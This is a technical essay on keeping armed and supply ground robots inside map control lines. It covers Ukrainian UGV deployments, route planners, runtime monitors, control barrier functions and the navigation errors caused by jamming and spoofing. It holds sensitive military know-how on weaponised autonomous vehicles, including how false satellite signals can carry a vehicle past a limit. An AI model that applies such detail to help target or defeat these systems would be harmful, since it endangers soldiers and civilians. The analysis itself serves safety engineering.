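The best-known combat case is an armed UGV that reportedly held a front-line position alone for 45 days in late 2025. The claim first became public through the robot's manufacturer, DevDroid, which interviewed the commander of NC13, the unit that operated it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* (2025) carried the story on 20 November, based on that interview. On 24 December, ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025) reported that NC13's parent formation, the 3rd Army Corps, had released a video and claimed that the enemy never entered the position and that no Ukrainian soldiers died there. Business Insider (2025) could not verify where or when the video was filmed.

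The robot is a Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun. In Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought*, Mykola Zinkevych, who commands NC13, said that no soldiers were at the position with the robot and that its main job was to fire on Russian troops to discourage them from advancing. Every 48 hours it went back to a crew sheltering about 4 km from the line of contact, who serviced the gun, reloaded it and recharged the batteries. This took four hours at first, and two hours after the company bought spare batteries with its own money.

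The accounts agree on little else, not even the date of the operation. A corps spokesperson dated it to "last summer" in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), and Business Insider's later article puts it in December. December cannot be right, because Euromaidan Press reported the operation in November. Summer is also doubtful, because Zinkevych's company was only formed in September 2025. The operation most likely took place between then and 20 November.

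"Held a position" is also a loose description. The spokesperson describes one key intersection under constant attack, while Zinkevych says the robot worked from several positions. Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* reports that it drove forward each day and pulled back to cover each evening. The unit seems to have kept one robot in combat for six weeks with frequent breaks, which is still impressive if true.

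According to Zinkevych, the company sent the robot wherever a command and observation post asked for it. DevDroid advertises that the vehicle can use AI to set its own course, but Business Insider could not establish the extent of that ability. The 45 days are therefore evidence that people can operate an armed robot remotely at the front for weeks, but not that a robot can keep itself inside an assigned area.

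The robot also did not take over the duties that come with being assigned an area, since a machine gun at a crossroads cannot control movement or clear fires. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, expects ground drones to struggle to hold territory and compares them to tanks without infantry in RUSI's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*. NC13's deputy commander told Reuters that UGVs cannot clear a trench or a building the way infantry can.

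### A route scanned in advance

In October 2026 the Lava regiment, part of the same Ukrainian National Guard corps that complained about the hours of concentration, sent a UGV on a 20 km supply run in the Kharkiv area. Software from a company called Apex AI drove 18.6 km of the route (93%) and an operator drove the other 1.4 km, according to the regiment's figures in LB.ua's *Військові полку Лава вперше провели успішну місію НРК під керуванням штучного інтелекту* (2026). Several later accounts contradict these figures by reporting nearly 20 km with no human help. One is Mukhina (2026), *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, whose headline includes "no one steering".

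A special UGV first drives the whole route and scans the terrain with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to build a 3D model. The supply vehicle then uses that model to follow the route. Its cameras detect the road, verges and obstacles, and its software steers. The operator can correct the track, set the speed for a stretch, or take over.

A fixed route limits movement much more tightly than a zone does. On the example map, the ground between the line of departure and BLUE is 2,000 m wide and 3,000 m deep, or 6 km². A vehicle that may go anywhere in this zone has to choose its own path and check it against four lines. Suppose the staff instead gives it a route that runs straight north for 2,700 m to the far edge of the objective, 600 m inside the western boundary. If the vehicle may stray 5 m to either side, it can use 0.027 km², less than half a percent of the zone. It would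 have to leave the route by 600 m to cross the western boundary and by 1,400 m to cross the eastern one.

The software only has to keep the vehicle on its route. It does not need boundary data, because a staff officer checks once, before the vehicle leaves, that the whole corridor lies inside the boundaries. The report at RED can be an action attached to the point 1,500 m along the route, and so can a halt if the order calls for one.

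The officer's check covers only the lines in force at the time. If the brigade pulls BLUE back from 3,000 m to 2,500 m while the vehicle is on its way, the last 200 m of the route will lie beyond the line, and the vehicle will drive them unless someone shortens the route. A blocked route may also require a detour. Going around a fallen tree takes the vehicle a few metres off the track, but going around a minefield might take it several hundred, and it would then need the lines to avoid crossing them. The regiment's statement, as LB.ua gives it, does not specify how far the software may leave the route before it must request permission.

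A scanning vehicle also has to drive the route first, which is reasonable for a supply run that the unit repeats every night. In an attack, it would have to cross the line of departure and drive to the objective in view of the enemy before the assault began. Shellfire can change the ground after the scan, and Noone notes that even drones with the latest machine vision have trouble on the churned-up terrain between the armies. For now, the method is much better suited to routes on the friendly side of the front.

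All of this evidence comes from one run, reported by the regiment, which had helped write the technical requirements and test the system. Its statement does not include the speed, the reason for the 1.4 km of manual driving or the number of earlier attempts, so outsiders cannot tell how typical the 93% figure is.

Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's UGV battalion, says the operator is turning from a driver into a dispatcher, and that he eventually wants one dispatcher for several robots. That would ease the shortage of operators but make it harder for them to keep each robot inside its lines. If one dispatcher has four robots, and each needs hand-driving 7% of the time, at random, at least one will need it about a quarter of the time. During that time nobody is watching the other three closely, so the route or the software has to keep them inside the lines.

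### Programmes elsewhere

Russia also uses ground robots in large numbers. Ukrainian drone units claim to have destroyed or disabled 4,073 of them between January and 23 November 2026, according to Фраза's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026). The count comes from strike videos, which cannot show how Russian units decide where the robots may drive.

The United States has done much of its work on self-driving in development programmes. The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle programme was meant to give armoured units an uncrewed vehicle for scouting and fighting, but the Army halted it in 2025. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has developed software for driving off road at speed through its RACER programme. RACER's vehicles find their own way across country between distant points, which is closer to what a vehicle must do inside an assigned zone than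 following a scanned track. But a vehicle can drive well and still cross a boundary, so speed and distance in these trials are weak evidence that it would stay inside one.

### Measuring whether a robot keeps to its lines

The Ukrainian figures do not measure whether robots stay within their assigned areas either. DELTA's published totals count missions but omit how many times a robot left its unit's area, how far it went, and whether anyone had agreed to it. Units earn points for each successful mission, which they can spend on new equipment. A robot that crossed a neighbour's area to deliver its load would presumably earn the same points as one that took a longer route to avoid it. Lava's 93% measures how much of the driving the software did, not whether the robot stayed within its area.

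A useful trial would record the vehicle's true position with an independent instrument and compare it with the lines in force at that moment. On the example map, the testers would note every crossing of the eastern boundary or BLUE, how far past the line the vehicle went, and how late its report at RED arrived. They would also count the operator's interventions, since these may be the reason the vehicle stayed within its lines. Because a robot that never left the line of departure would also cross no boundary, they would have to count completed deliveries too.

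The test should also place the lines where they restrict the vehicle's route, because a vehicle with no knowledge of boundaries will pass if the best path lies well inside the zone. A harder test would put the only good track 50 m beyond the eastern boundary, or move BLUE back by 500 m when the vehicle is halfway to it.

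## How can a vehicle's software be made to obey a line on the map?

The Lava regiment's supply vehicle needed no boundary data because a person could check its route against the lines before it left. But a vehicle that chooses its own route across the zone has to store each line as coordinates with a rule attached. Its software has to find a route that satisfies those rules and keep following them when the vehicle swerves around an unexpected obstacle, such as a fallen tree.

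### From a drawn symbol to a rule

Command software already stores the lines drawn on a map. In Palantir's *MILSTD 2525C Symbol*, which documents one company's product, a tactical graphic has a symbol code for its type and a list of anchor points for its position and shape. BLUE would be stored as the code for a limit of advance plus two points, one on each lateral boundary, both 3,000 m forward.

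That is enough to draw BLUE, but a vehicle also needs a record of which side is off limits, which the points do not provide. The off-limits side depends on the direction of the attack for BLUE and on whose vehicle it is for the eastern boundary. The attacking unit's UGV must stay west of that boundary and the neighbour's must stay east of it, although both load the same coordinates.

The lines also need different kinds of rule. For RED, the software has to compare the vehicle's last position with its present one and send a report the first time the vehicle passes 1,500 m. The vehicle must stay between the boundaries, so the software has to check its position continuously. At BLUE, the vehicle must stop. In the table, x is the distance across the zone in metres and y is the distance forward.

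| Line | Condition to test | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Line of departure | y is below 0 until the ordered time | Hold the vehicle back until then, and ignore the line afterwards |
| RED | y passes 1,500 going north | Send one report and keep moving |
| RED, with an order to halt | y reaches 1,500 and no release has arrived | Report, stop and wait |
| Lateral boundaries | x stays between 0 and 2,000 | Keep the vehicle inside, unless a human has recorded an agreed crossing |
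| BLUE | y stays at or below 3,000 | Stop the vehicle, but let it fire beyond the line |

A geofence is a set of coordinates that triggers an action. If a programmer stores all of these lines as geofences with the same action, the UGV will behave wrongly at either RED or BLUE. If the action is to stop, the UGV halts at RED, 900 m short of the objective and perhaps on an exposed crest, and waits for a release that nobody plans to send. If the action is to send an alert, the UGV behaves correctly at RED, but at BLUE it sends another alert and drives on into ground where the gunners expect no friendly forces.

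Geofencing software often needs a closed shape, but a zone has no front edge. On the example map, BLUE can serve as the fourth side. If the brigade lifts BLUE so that the unit can pursue the enemy, someone has to make up a new edge, which will look the same as an ordered one to anyone who later uses the file.

The drawing can also be wrong by a few metres. *Draw Rules for Control Measures*, a reference for software that draws these symbols, calls for as many anchor points as it takes to reflect an area's size and shape. Staff officers in a hurry will use fewer. Suppose a boundary follows the edge of a road around a bend with a radius of 500 m, and an officer clicks a point every 200 m. The straight segments between the points cut up to 10 m inside the bend. A soldier looking at the map would see that the boundary is meant to follow the road, but software that tests only coordinates could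 place a vehicle on the wrong side of the line while it drives down the middle of its own unit's road.

### What the order formats carry

The symbol codes come from MIL-STD-2525, the American standard for military map symbols, or from APP-6, its NATO counterpart. The Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology*, the 2014 edition of the American standard, describes its contents as symbols for displaying information in command systems. A display standard can omit the rule behind each symbol because its readers learned the rules in training. Programmers therefore have to write a table that turns each code into a rule, working from doctrine such as Appendix A of FM 3-90. The table has to match the edition the codes come from because, as Palantir notes, their format depends on the version of the standard. If a vehicle receives a code that is missing from its table, it should prompt the staff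 to identify the line rather than ignore it, because the line could be a limit of advance.

A symbol also cannot express most of what the written order adds, such as "halt on RED". C2SIM, a standard for exchanging orders and reports between command systems and simulators, comes closer to doing so. *Command and Control System to Simulation System Interoperation* (Pullen, Corner and colleagues, 2019) describes C2SIM as it stood before the standards body voted on it. C2SIM replaces two older standards, MSDL and C-BML, which used different data models and fitted together badly. MSDL described the starting situation, including the lines on the map. C-BML expressed orders in terms of who, what, when, where and why, and its designers intended it for robots as well as for command systems and simulators.

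C2SIM puts units, map graphics and tasks into one data model. An extension for land operations divides a plan into phases, and according to Pullen and colleagues, a phase can start on an event, the completion of another phase, or an order. This suits phase lines well, because the drive to RED can be one phase and the drive from RED to the objective the next. If the commander wants a halt at RED, the second phase starts on an order. Otherwise it starts when the first one ends. *C2SIM Operationalization Extended to Autonomous Systems* describes work by NATO's Modelling and Simulation Centre of Excellence on extending the standard to robots.

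Robots' own formats are usually much simpler. *Prävention und Beseitigung von Fehlerursachen im Kontext von unbemannten Fahrzeugen* (Schnakenbeck, Sieber and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by engineers at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, defines a mission as a sequence of commands with parameters, such as a move command with a target position and a speed. Such a sequence can take a vehicle to the objective without including any line from the map. The paper recommends sending restrictions alongside the mission, worded so that other missions can reuse them. Armies already handle control measures in much this way, since one boundary applies to every task a unit performs inside it.

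The reason for the line seems to be missing at every level. C-BML has a "why", but it belongs to the task, so an order could explain why the unit should seize the objective without explaining why BLUE is there. The omission matters because the seriousness of a crossing depends on the reason for the line, as it did at the 70 Easting and at Argentan. A short list of coded reasons would help, such as "friendly fire expected beyond", "risk of overextension" and "political limit". The vehicle would not have to reason about the code. If it requested permission to cross BLUE, the operator would see "friendly fire expected beyond" next to the request.

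*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) gives an example of a fuller order, in which a UGV has to carry an injured soldier to safety. The commander chooses one of several courses of action, tells the UGV to put concealment ahead of speed, and orders it to report back if its exposure to detection rises above nominal limits. The UGV then gives a back brief, repeating the mission, its chosen route and the main constraints to the commander. A back brief that covered map lines would expose many of the errors described so far. For example, the commander would immediately correct a vehicle that said "I will halt at RED".

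### Choosing a route that stays inside the lines

Most route planners divide the ground into a grid and search for the chain of cells from start to goal with the lowest total penalty. The penalty can be based on distance, time, danger or a mixture. A planner can treat a line as a hard constraint by deleting every cell beyond it, or as a soft constraint by keeping those cells available at a higher penalty.

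Suppose the planner adds a penalty equal to 5 m of driving for every metre travelled beyond the eastern boundary. A short cut across 100 m of the neighbouring unit's ground then counts as 500 m longer than it is. If the best permitted route is 600 m longer than the short cut, the planner crosses the boundary. Doubling the penalty to 10 m keeps the vehicle inside, but if a minefield makes the permitted route 1,200 m longer than the short cut, the planner crosses again. A long enough detour will outweigh any finite penalty. The neighbouring unit's soldiers do not know what the penalty is and may shoot at a vehicle that crosses.

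Soft costs work well for things that are a matter of degree. The US Army's Demo III experimental vehicle used them to weigh path length, distance from a reference path, obstacles and slope, according to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002). The council pointed out that developers set such weights by rule of thumb and that finding good ones for every terrain and weather would take a lot of experimentation. That is tolerable for slope, but whether a vehicle respects a boundary should not depend on how well someone tuned a weight.

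Demo III also had something close to a phase line. Its software could plan separately for up to four vehicles, and the operator marked transition points where they had to coordinate. The National Research Council went further, writing that a UGV must be able to report when it crosses control measures. It listed control graphics from the unit's orders among the information the vehicle would need, and judged the work on such tactical behaviour to be very immature.

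*ARGUS* (Soares and Grilo, 2025) presents military route-planning software from Portugal that still leaves out phase lines, boundaries and limits of advance. The software plans UGV routes from terrain data, intelligence about threats and the commander's priorities. It divides the map into cells 25 m wide and gives each one a risk R, the probability that the enemy detects the vehicle there multiplied by the consequences. The chance of surviving a whole route is the product of (1 − R) over all its cells. Search algorithms work with sums, so ARGUS adds up −log(1 − R) and looks for the smallest total, which gives the route with the best chance of survival.

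The commander chooses between three modes. Balanced mode minimises α × time + (1 − α) × risk, with time and risk scaled to be comparable. The commander sets α between 0 and 1. Fast-within-Risk finds the quickest route on which no cell exceeds a risk ceiling, and Safe-within-Time finds the least risky route that meets a time limit. The ceiling and the time limit are hard constraints, whereas Balanced mode has none.

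Soares and Grilo tested the modes on a model of a 30 km² training area. The fastest route was 4.45 km long and took just under 20 minutes, with practically no chance of survival. The safest was 13.17 km long and took 133 minutes, with a 36% chance of survival. The best chance was 2.3% with a 30-minute limit and 12.1% with a 40-minute limit. These percentages depend on the threats they put into the model, so the differences between routes are more informative than the percentages themselves.

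The safest route followed the perimeter of the area to avoid the dangerous ground in the middle. The planner takes no boundary, phase line or limit of advance as an input, so nothing kept the route away from the edges. Other planners that avoid the enemy will probably also produce routes along the edges. Ground near a lateral boundary, and especially just beyond it, is next to a friendly unit and may have few known threats. On the example map, such a planner could easily choose a route through the neighbour's area as the safest way to the objective.

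Adding the lines would not be difficult, because ARGUS already leaves two neighbouring cells unlinked if a fixed obstacle lies between them. A programmer could load the boundaries and BLUE as obstacles and leave RED out. In these tests ARGUS planned routes for a formation 300 m wide, so the planner would also have to keep the centre of the route between 150 m and 1,850 m from one side of the 2,000 m zone to keep the whole formation inside it.

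It is harder to decide what a planner should do when no route satisfies a hard constraint. When a strict risk ceiling made a direct route impossible, ARGUS switched to a fallback. The route for the strictest ceiling has the same length, time and survival chance as the safest route in balanced mode, so the fallback probably returned the least risky route it could find, whether or not that route met the ceiling. This is sensible for a risk ceiling, but a planner that handled BLUE in the same way would return a route across it without reporting that it had dropped the rule. If deleting the forbidden cells leaves no route, the planner should report that the problem is infeasible, so that a human can choose which rule to relax or the system can apply a ranking of the rules fixed in advance.

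Routes also exceeded their time limits. Soares and Grilo introduced new threats halfway along each route and let ARGUS repair the affected stretch. The repaired route for the 30-minute limit took 45 minutes. This overrun was permitted, because the commander sets how much extra time a repair may use, and it more than tripled the chance of survival. A limit of advance, however, cannot allow a percentage overrun, which at 50% would extend BLUE to 4,500 m. A repair must also respect the same lines as the original plan, because a detour around a new threat can take a vehicle over a boundary.

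Some planners turn a soft penalty into a hard limit. *A Risk-aware Planning Framework of UGVs in Off-Road Environment* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that gives each hazard a danger value, which is highest close to the hazard and fades with distance. The planner adds up the values from all nearby hazards and treats ground as impassable where the total passes a threshold. This makes sense for a swamp but would represent a boundary poorly, because the ground is fully permitted right up to the line and forbidden immediately beyond it.

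Planners can also put a hard limit on a probability, which is useful when nobody knows exactly where the danger is. *Information-Driven Collaborative Autonomy for Heterogeneous UAV/UGV Teams* (Pilipovsky, 2026) combines such limits with a penalty for the remaining risk. Drones search the ground ahead, and the UGVs may move only while the estimated risk on the rest of their route is below a set threshold. The threshold works like an order to halt at a phase line until the scouts report, except that software gives the release. Pilipovsky, an engineer at the defence company RTX, tested the method only in simulation. With a map line, the main uncertainty is usually the vehicle's own position, and a planner can allow for it by keeping a margin from the line.

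A good plan can also lose its constraints when it is transferred to the vehicle. At a Portuguese army exercise in 2025, Soares and Grilo exported an ARGUS route as a waypoint file and loaded it into the control software of a remotely operated UGV called Vigilant. This showed that the two programs could exchange a route. But a waypoint file lists only places to go, so it omits the risk ceiling or time limit that shaped the route, and it would also omit BLUE. Once the vehicle leaves the planned route, it has no onboard record of which ground the planner had ruled out.

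### Catching a crossing before it happens

A runtime monitor can enforce a line on the map. It is separate software that stores the rules, checks the vehicle's movement against them and overrides the driving software if the vehicle is about to break one. The monitor does not depend on how the planner chose the route, which helps if the planner is complicated or its developers keep changing it.

Schnakenbeck and colleagues combine a monitor with a check before departure. They convert the mission plan into the kind of step-by-step chart engineers use for factory controls. A program called a model checker then examines every order in which the steps could happen. For example, they confirmed that their plan would never send two vehicles to the same place at once. The method can also express rules that one event must always lead to another, such as that a vehicle that picks up an object must eventually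 put it down. "Every crossing of RED leads to a report" has the same logical form, so a staff could check the plan for a missing report before the vehicle leaves.

The check cannot cover what the vehicle meets on the way, so the monitor applies two further rules. First, if the vehicle's predicted position is in a prohibited area, the monitor warns of an impending fault and halves the vehicle's speed, which gives it time to find another path. If the new path also enters the area, the monitor slows the vehicle again. The prediction can come from the planned waypoints or, failing that, from the vehicle's current course and speed projected a few seconds ahead. Second, if the vehicle is already inside the area, the monitor sets its speed to zero. Schnakenbeck and colleagues also want a human to receive the warnings.

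Suppose the monitor looks 5 s ahead and treats everything north of BLUE as prohibited. A UGV driving north at 5 m/s triggers the first rule 25 m from the line and slows to 2.5 m/s. It now covers only 12.5 m in 5 s, so the rule next applies at that distance and cuts the speed to 1.25 m/s. The rule applies again at 6.25 m, and so on. Halving never brings the speed to zero, so a vehicle that responds perfectly creeps towards BLUE without reaching it. If the vehicle responds late, it may cross the line, and the second rule stops it only after it has crossed.

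A vehicle that has stopped north of BLUE is exposed to friendly fire, and the second rule as written would keep it there. The monitor sets the speed to zero whenever the vehicle is inside the area, which also prevents it from driving back out. For a limit of advance, the rule should allow movement back towards the line.

The evidence for the method is also limited. Schnakenbeck and colleagues demonstrated it with one ground vehicle and one drone, which together moved a parcel from a factory hall to a fenced site. Cones marked a prohibited area between the hall and the site. The researchers report that the mission succeeded but give no measurements of how close the vehicle came to the prohibited area or how quickly it slowed.

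### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions are a smoother way to do the same job. An engineer defines a quantity h that is positive on permitted ground, zero on the line and negative beyond it. For BLUE, the natural choice is the distance left to the line:

h = 3,000 − y

The software then limits how fast h may shrink. The condition is dh/dt ≥ −a·h, where a is a positive number that the engineer chooses. When the vehicle drives north at speed v, h shrinks at the rate v, so the condition becomes:

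v ≤ a·h

The closer the vehicle is to BLUE, the slower it may approach, and at the line its permitted speed is zero. With a = 0.2 per second, it may drive at 5 m/s when 25 m from the line and at 2 m/s when 10 m away. The halving rule with a 5 s prediction applied at these same distances, because 0.2 is 1 divided by 5. That rule is in effect a stepped version of this formula.

The limit applies only to movement towards the line. A UGV 2 m south of BLUE may approach it at no more than 0.4 m/s, but it can drive east or west along it at full speed. The monitor changes the driving software's commands as little as it can, so commands to a vehicle well inside the zone pass through unchanged. If the vehicle is beyond BLUE, h is negative and so is the permitted speed. At 5 m past the line, the vehicle has to drive south at 1 m/s or more, whereas the German rule would have kept it stationary.

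The other lines can be handled the same way. The eastern boundary is h = 2,000 − x, and the western one is h = x. An order to halt on RED becomes h = 1,500 − y, which the software applies until it receives the release. The constraint for the line of departure is instead switched off at a set time. A plain phase line needs no barrier function because it does not restrict movement.

A speed limit is useful only if the vehicle can stop within the distance it leaves. At 5 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s before the brakes act, the vehicle first covers 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 m. Braking at 2 m/s² then takes 5² ÷ (2 × 2) = 6.25 m. The total is 8.75 m, well within the 25 m available. The same calculation works closer to the line:

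| Distance to BLUE | Highest speed towards it | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 5 m/s | 8.75 m |
| 10 m | 2 m/s | 2 m |
| 5 m | 1 m/s | 0.75 m |

If a is too large, the vehicle cannot stop in time. With a = 1 per second, the software could apply the formula correctly and still let the vehicle drive at 5 m/s until it was 5 m from BLUE. The vehicle would then need 8.75 m to stop and would end up 3.75 m past the line. A very small a makes the approach slow. With a = 0.02, the vehicle could approach at only 6 m/s from the far edge of the objective, 300 m short of BLUE, and would be down to 1 m/s with 50 m still to go.

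### What the guarantee assumes

A vehicle that starts south of BLUE and always keeps to the speed limit will never cross the line, provided that several of the formula's assumptions hold in the field.

One is the vehicle's estimated position, which the software uses to calculate h. If that estimate is 10 m too far south, the vehicle can stop 10 m beyond the line while reporting that it has not crossed it.

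The vehicle also has to brake as hard as the engineer assumed. On wet clay or ice, a tracked vehicle might decelerate at only 0.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². Its stopping distance from 5 m/s is then 2.5 + 25 = 27.5 m, which is more than the 25 m the formula leaves. Engineers can set the assumed deceleration, *a*, for the worst ground they expect, but the vehicle will then be slower than it needs to be everywhere else.

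The stored line has to be the right one as well. If someone types 3,500 instead of 3,000, the vehicle will stop 500 m too far north. A separate monitor will not catch the mistake if it reads the same file as the planner, so a person has to compare the loaded lines with the order. This is another use for the back brief in *Meaningful Human Command*. The brigade can also move a correct line. If it pulls BLUE back to 2,500 m when the vehicle is at 2,600 m, h jumps to −100 and the formula calls for a retreat at 20 m/s, faster than many UGVs can drive. The programmer has to cap that speed and accept that the vehicle will be on the wrong side of the line for a while.

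Finally, the vehicle must have somewhere safe to stop. The formula lets it stop anywhere short of BLUE, including on a bare ridge. A staff officer could reduce this risk by adding a preferred stopping place to the order, such as a hedge 2,940 m forward. The vehicle would halt there unless its task took it farther, and BLUE would remain the outer limit.

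## Can the vehicle tell where it is, and whether the line still stands?

The software calculates the vehicle's distance from BLUE by subtracting the vehicle's position from the line's. Either position can be wrong. Jamming near the front often leaves a vehicle without a satellite position, so the software has to estimate how far the vehicle has driven. The 3,000 m stored for BLUE may also be out of date, because the brigade can move the line while the vehicle is out of contact.

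### Jamming and spoofing

A vehicle with a good satellite signal has little trouble finding its position. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) describes tests of an off-road vehicle whose navigation unit combined satellite signals with motion sensors and reported an accuracy of 3.6 cm (one standard deviation). A vehicle with that accuracy could safely stop about 11 cm short of BLUE.

Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so an enemy can disrupt them easily. Jamming drowns them in noise, and spoofing replaces them with imitations that make the receiver calculate a false position. GPS works only intermittently near the Ukrainian front, according to Militarnyi's *Jamming that even satellites can hear* (2026). Researchers have few chances to measure the effect because transmitting interference on these frequencies is generally illegal. One is Jammertest, a yearly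 field trial in Norway. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) describes the 2024 trial, in which a car with receivers on its roof drove around a village below a mountain where the jammers and spoofers were placed. A jammer of at most 1.6 W substantially reduced the receiver's accuracy.

Near a line, spoofing is more dangerous than jamming because a spoofed receiver still reports a position as usual. A jammed receiver usually reports that it has no position, so the software can switch to another method. If false signals place the UGV's reported position 400 m south of its true one, it will drive to 3,400 m and record a correct stop at BLUE.

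The software can catch a crude attack by comparing the change in satellite position with the distance measured at the wheels. If the vehicle has driven 200 m since the last check but its satellite position has moved 600 m, the software should reject the satellite position. An enemy who shifts the position gradually is harder to catch, because a shift of a few metres in every hundred driven looks like ordinary error in the wheel measurements.

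### Dead reckoning and its drift

Without satellite navigation, a vehicle can estimate its position by dead reckoning, which adds its movements to its last known position. It counts wheel turns to get the distance and uses a gyroscope to get the direction. The error grows with distance because each estimate starts from the one before.

For *One year in a forest*, Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026) drove a half-tonne UGV over six routes in a Quebec forest for a year, in temperatures from −34 °C to 25 °C. They tested nine methods on 64 km of data. Dead reckoning drifted by 3.6% of the distance on average, and by 5.4% and 5.6% on the two routes with the most off-trail ground, where the vehicle slipped on steep slopes and hit trees and boulders.

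Only lidar consistently reduced this drift, though Boxan and colleagues had expected cameras and radar to do so too. One lidar method had an average error below 1%, while the best camera method was off by 8.7% and both radar methods did worse than dead reckoning. Snow explains part of the cameras' error. The software follows distinctive points from one image to the next, and the most useful points are on the ground close to the vehicle, but untouched snow looks the same everywhere. In summer, 56% of the points that one method found were in the lower half of the image, compared with 1.8% in winter. In *Pushing Radar Odometry Beyond the Pavement* (2026), two radar methods that performed well on roads became much less accurate on rough routes with ravines and detours off the trail.

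The Quebec percentages cover stretches of 100 to 300 m, and the researchers realigned the estimated track with the true one between stretches. A vehicle that drives 2,000 m without correction could do worse, because an error in its heading makes its position error grow as it drives.

Heading errors mostly increase the risk of crossing a lateral boundary. If the UGV on the example map is meant to drive north but heads 2° to one side, after 2,000 m it is 70 m off course but little more than a metre short. Distance errors matter more at BLUE. If the wheels spin in mud, the vehicle measures more distance than it has covered and stops too early. If they lock and slide downhill, it measures too little and can end up past the line.

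### Matching the surroundings to a stored map

A vehicle can remove the accumulated drift by matching camera, radar or lidar data to a stored map to recognise where it is. This works well on a route the robot has driven before. In *DRT&R* (2026), a robot using radar repeated earlier routes with a typical error of 6.2 cm over 6.5 km of testing. The Lava regiment's pre-scanned supply route relies on the same idea. But this error is the distance from the earlier track, so somebody also has to know where that track lies in relation to BLUE.

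Stored maps also go out of date. Boxan and colleagues tested winter data against summer maps and summer data against winter maps. One lidar method worked well with nearly every combination, but another was 44.5% off when it compared winter data with a summer map. One camera method lost track of its position within 100 m, and another could not find its starting position at all. The radar method briefly tried to recover, then used dead reckoning for the rest of the run. This fallback is sensible if the software that keeps the vehicle behind a line is notified of the switch and allows for more error. The maps in these tests were a few months old, but artillery can change the ground within hours.

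In an attack, nobody has driven the ground ahead, but the army will probably have aerial photographs of it. *GOOSELoc* (Deuser, Mortimer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software can locate a vehicle on such a photograph. The test used 9,356 scenes from the countryside and towns south of Munich. Each scene has four camera images and a lidar scan from the vehicle, plus an aerial photograph about 205 m across. With a rough compass heading, the best method had a median error of 12.2 m on paved roads and 15.4 m on unpaved ground. Without a heading, the median error was about 22 m overall. Always guessing the centre of the photograph would have given a median error of 41.5 m.

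Unlike dead reckoning, this method does not become less accurate as the vehicle travels. If a vehicle's estimate had drifted by 50 m, one good match could reduce the error to about 15 m. The vehicle would have to match often, though, because the results do not cover an estimate that is already 100 m out. In the test, the vehicle was never more than about 51 m north, south, east or west of the photograph's centre. All the photographs also date from summer, and the scenes come from a single region. Deuser and colleagues describe the errors when the vehicle's heading is unknown as "far from deployment-grade".

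Aircraft can see the ground more easily, but their navigation also depends on what is below them. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) describes a drone that compares terrain heights with a stored map. Given a deliberately wrong starting position, it reduced the error to about 4 m once trees came into view. Over open fields it relied mostly on tracking its own movement. In UNN's *Insensitive to electronic warfare, but dependent on databases*, the aviation expert Bohdan Dolintse says that Russian missiles that navigate by camera need terrain images taken at different times of day. A ground robot that might attack at dawn or in the evening would presumably need the same.

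### Could the vehicle use the river itself?

Soldiers kept to lines on the ground long before satellite navigation because commanders drew them along recognisable features, such as rivers, where troops could stop even if they had lost track of their grid reference. According to FM 3-90, the Department of the Army's *Tactics* (2023), the probable line of deployment is usually a feature that troops can make out even in poor visibility.

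If BLUE followed a stream, a vehicle that detected the stream could stop at the bank even if its estimated position was off by 150 m. It would still need a rough position to tell that stream from others. The vehicle will stop too soon if its software mistakes a drainage ditch for the stream, and it may drive across the stream if the bed is dry and overgrown. Some lines, like the eastings in the Iraqi desert, follow no terrain feature.

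In 2002 the National Research Council wanted UGVs to correct their positions by recognising landmarks, but wrote that nobody really knew how well a vehicle could detect a road while driving cross-country. Newer methods can correct a position without detecting the road, by matching the shape of the vehicle's track to mapped roads. *Odometer-Agnostic Drift Correction Using OpenStreetMap Lane Geometry* (2026) cut the average errors of two lidar methods this way, one from 334 m to 19 m and the other from 83 m to 12 m. The tests used recordings of cars following roads. A UGV that crosses a road at a right angle gets much less information from it.

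A similar method uses the planned route as the reference. In *Route-Constrained Robust Fusion Estimation for MEMS/GNSS Integrated Navigation of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2026), a car's position error grew after it lost satellite signals, especially on curves, and the software pulled the estimate back towards the route. This is risky near a boundary because, if the vehicle has left its route, the correction hides the departure. The test could not have revealed this problem because it measured the estimate's distance from the route rather than from the car's true position.

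The safest rule for BLUE is probably to stop at the stream or at the coordinates, whichever comes first. If the vehicle detects a stream that isn't there, it stops short of the line, and if it misses the real stream, it still stops at the coordinates.

### How far short of the line to stop

A vehicle can allow for an uncertain position by stopping short of the line. Suppose the UGV loses its satellite signal 700 m past the line of departure. When it reaches the far edge of the objective at 2,700 m, it has driven 2,000 m by dead reckoning. Assume that its error in the forward direction follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero. To have a 99.9% chance of really being behind BLUE, it must keep an estimated distance from the line of:

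margin = 3.09 × standard error

The factor is 3.09 because 0.1% of the area under a bell curve lies more than 3.09 standard errors above the middle. For a 95% chance the factor is 1.645, and for 99% it is 2.326.

| Standard error, as a share of distance driven | After 2,000 m | Margin for 95% | Margin for 99% | Margin for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 m | 33 m | 47 m | 62 m |
| 2.9% | 58 m | 95 m | 135 m | 179 m |
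| 5% | 100 m | 164 m | 233 m | 309 m |

The middle row roughly matches average dead reckoning in Quebec. The 3.6% error measured there is the full distance between the estimated and true positions. If errors are equally large forwards and sideways, this gives a forward standard error of about 2.9%. For the two off-trail routes, the same conversion gives a standard error of about 4.4% and a 99.9% margin of about 270 m.

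At 1%, the vehicle can use the whole objective and most of the 300 m between the objective and BLUE. At 5%, it has to stop a few metres before the objective's far edge, and it must also allow for its stopping distance.

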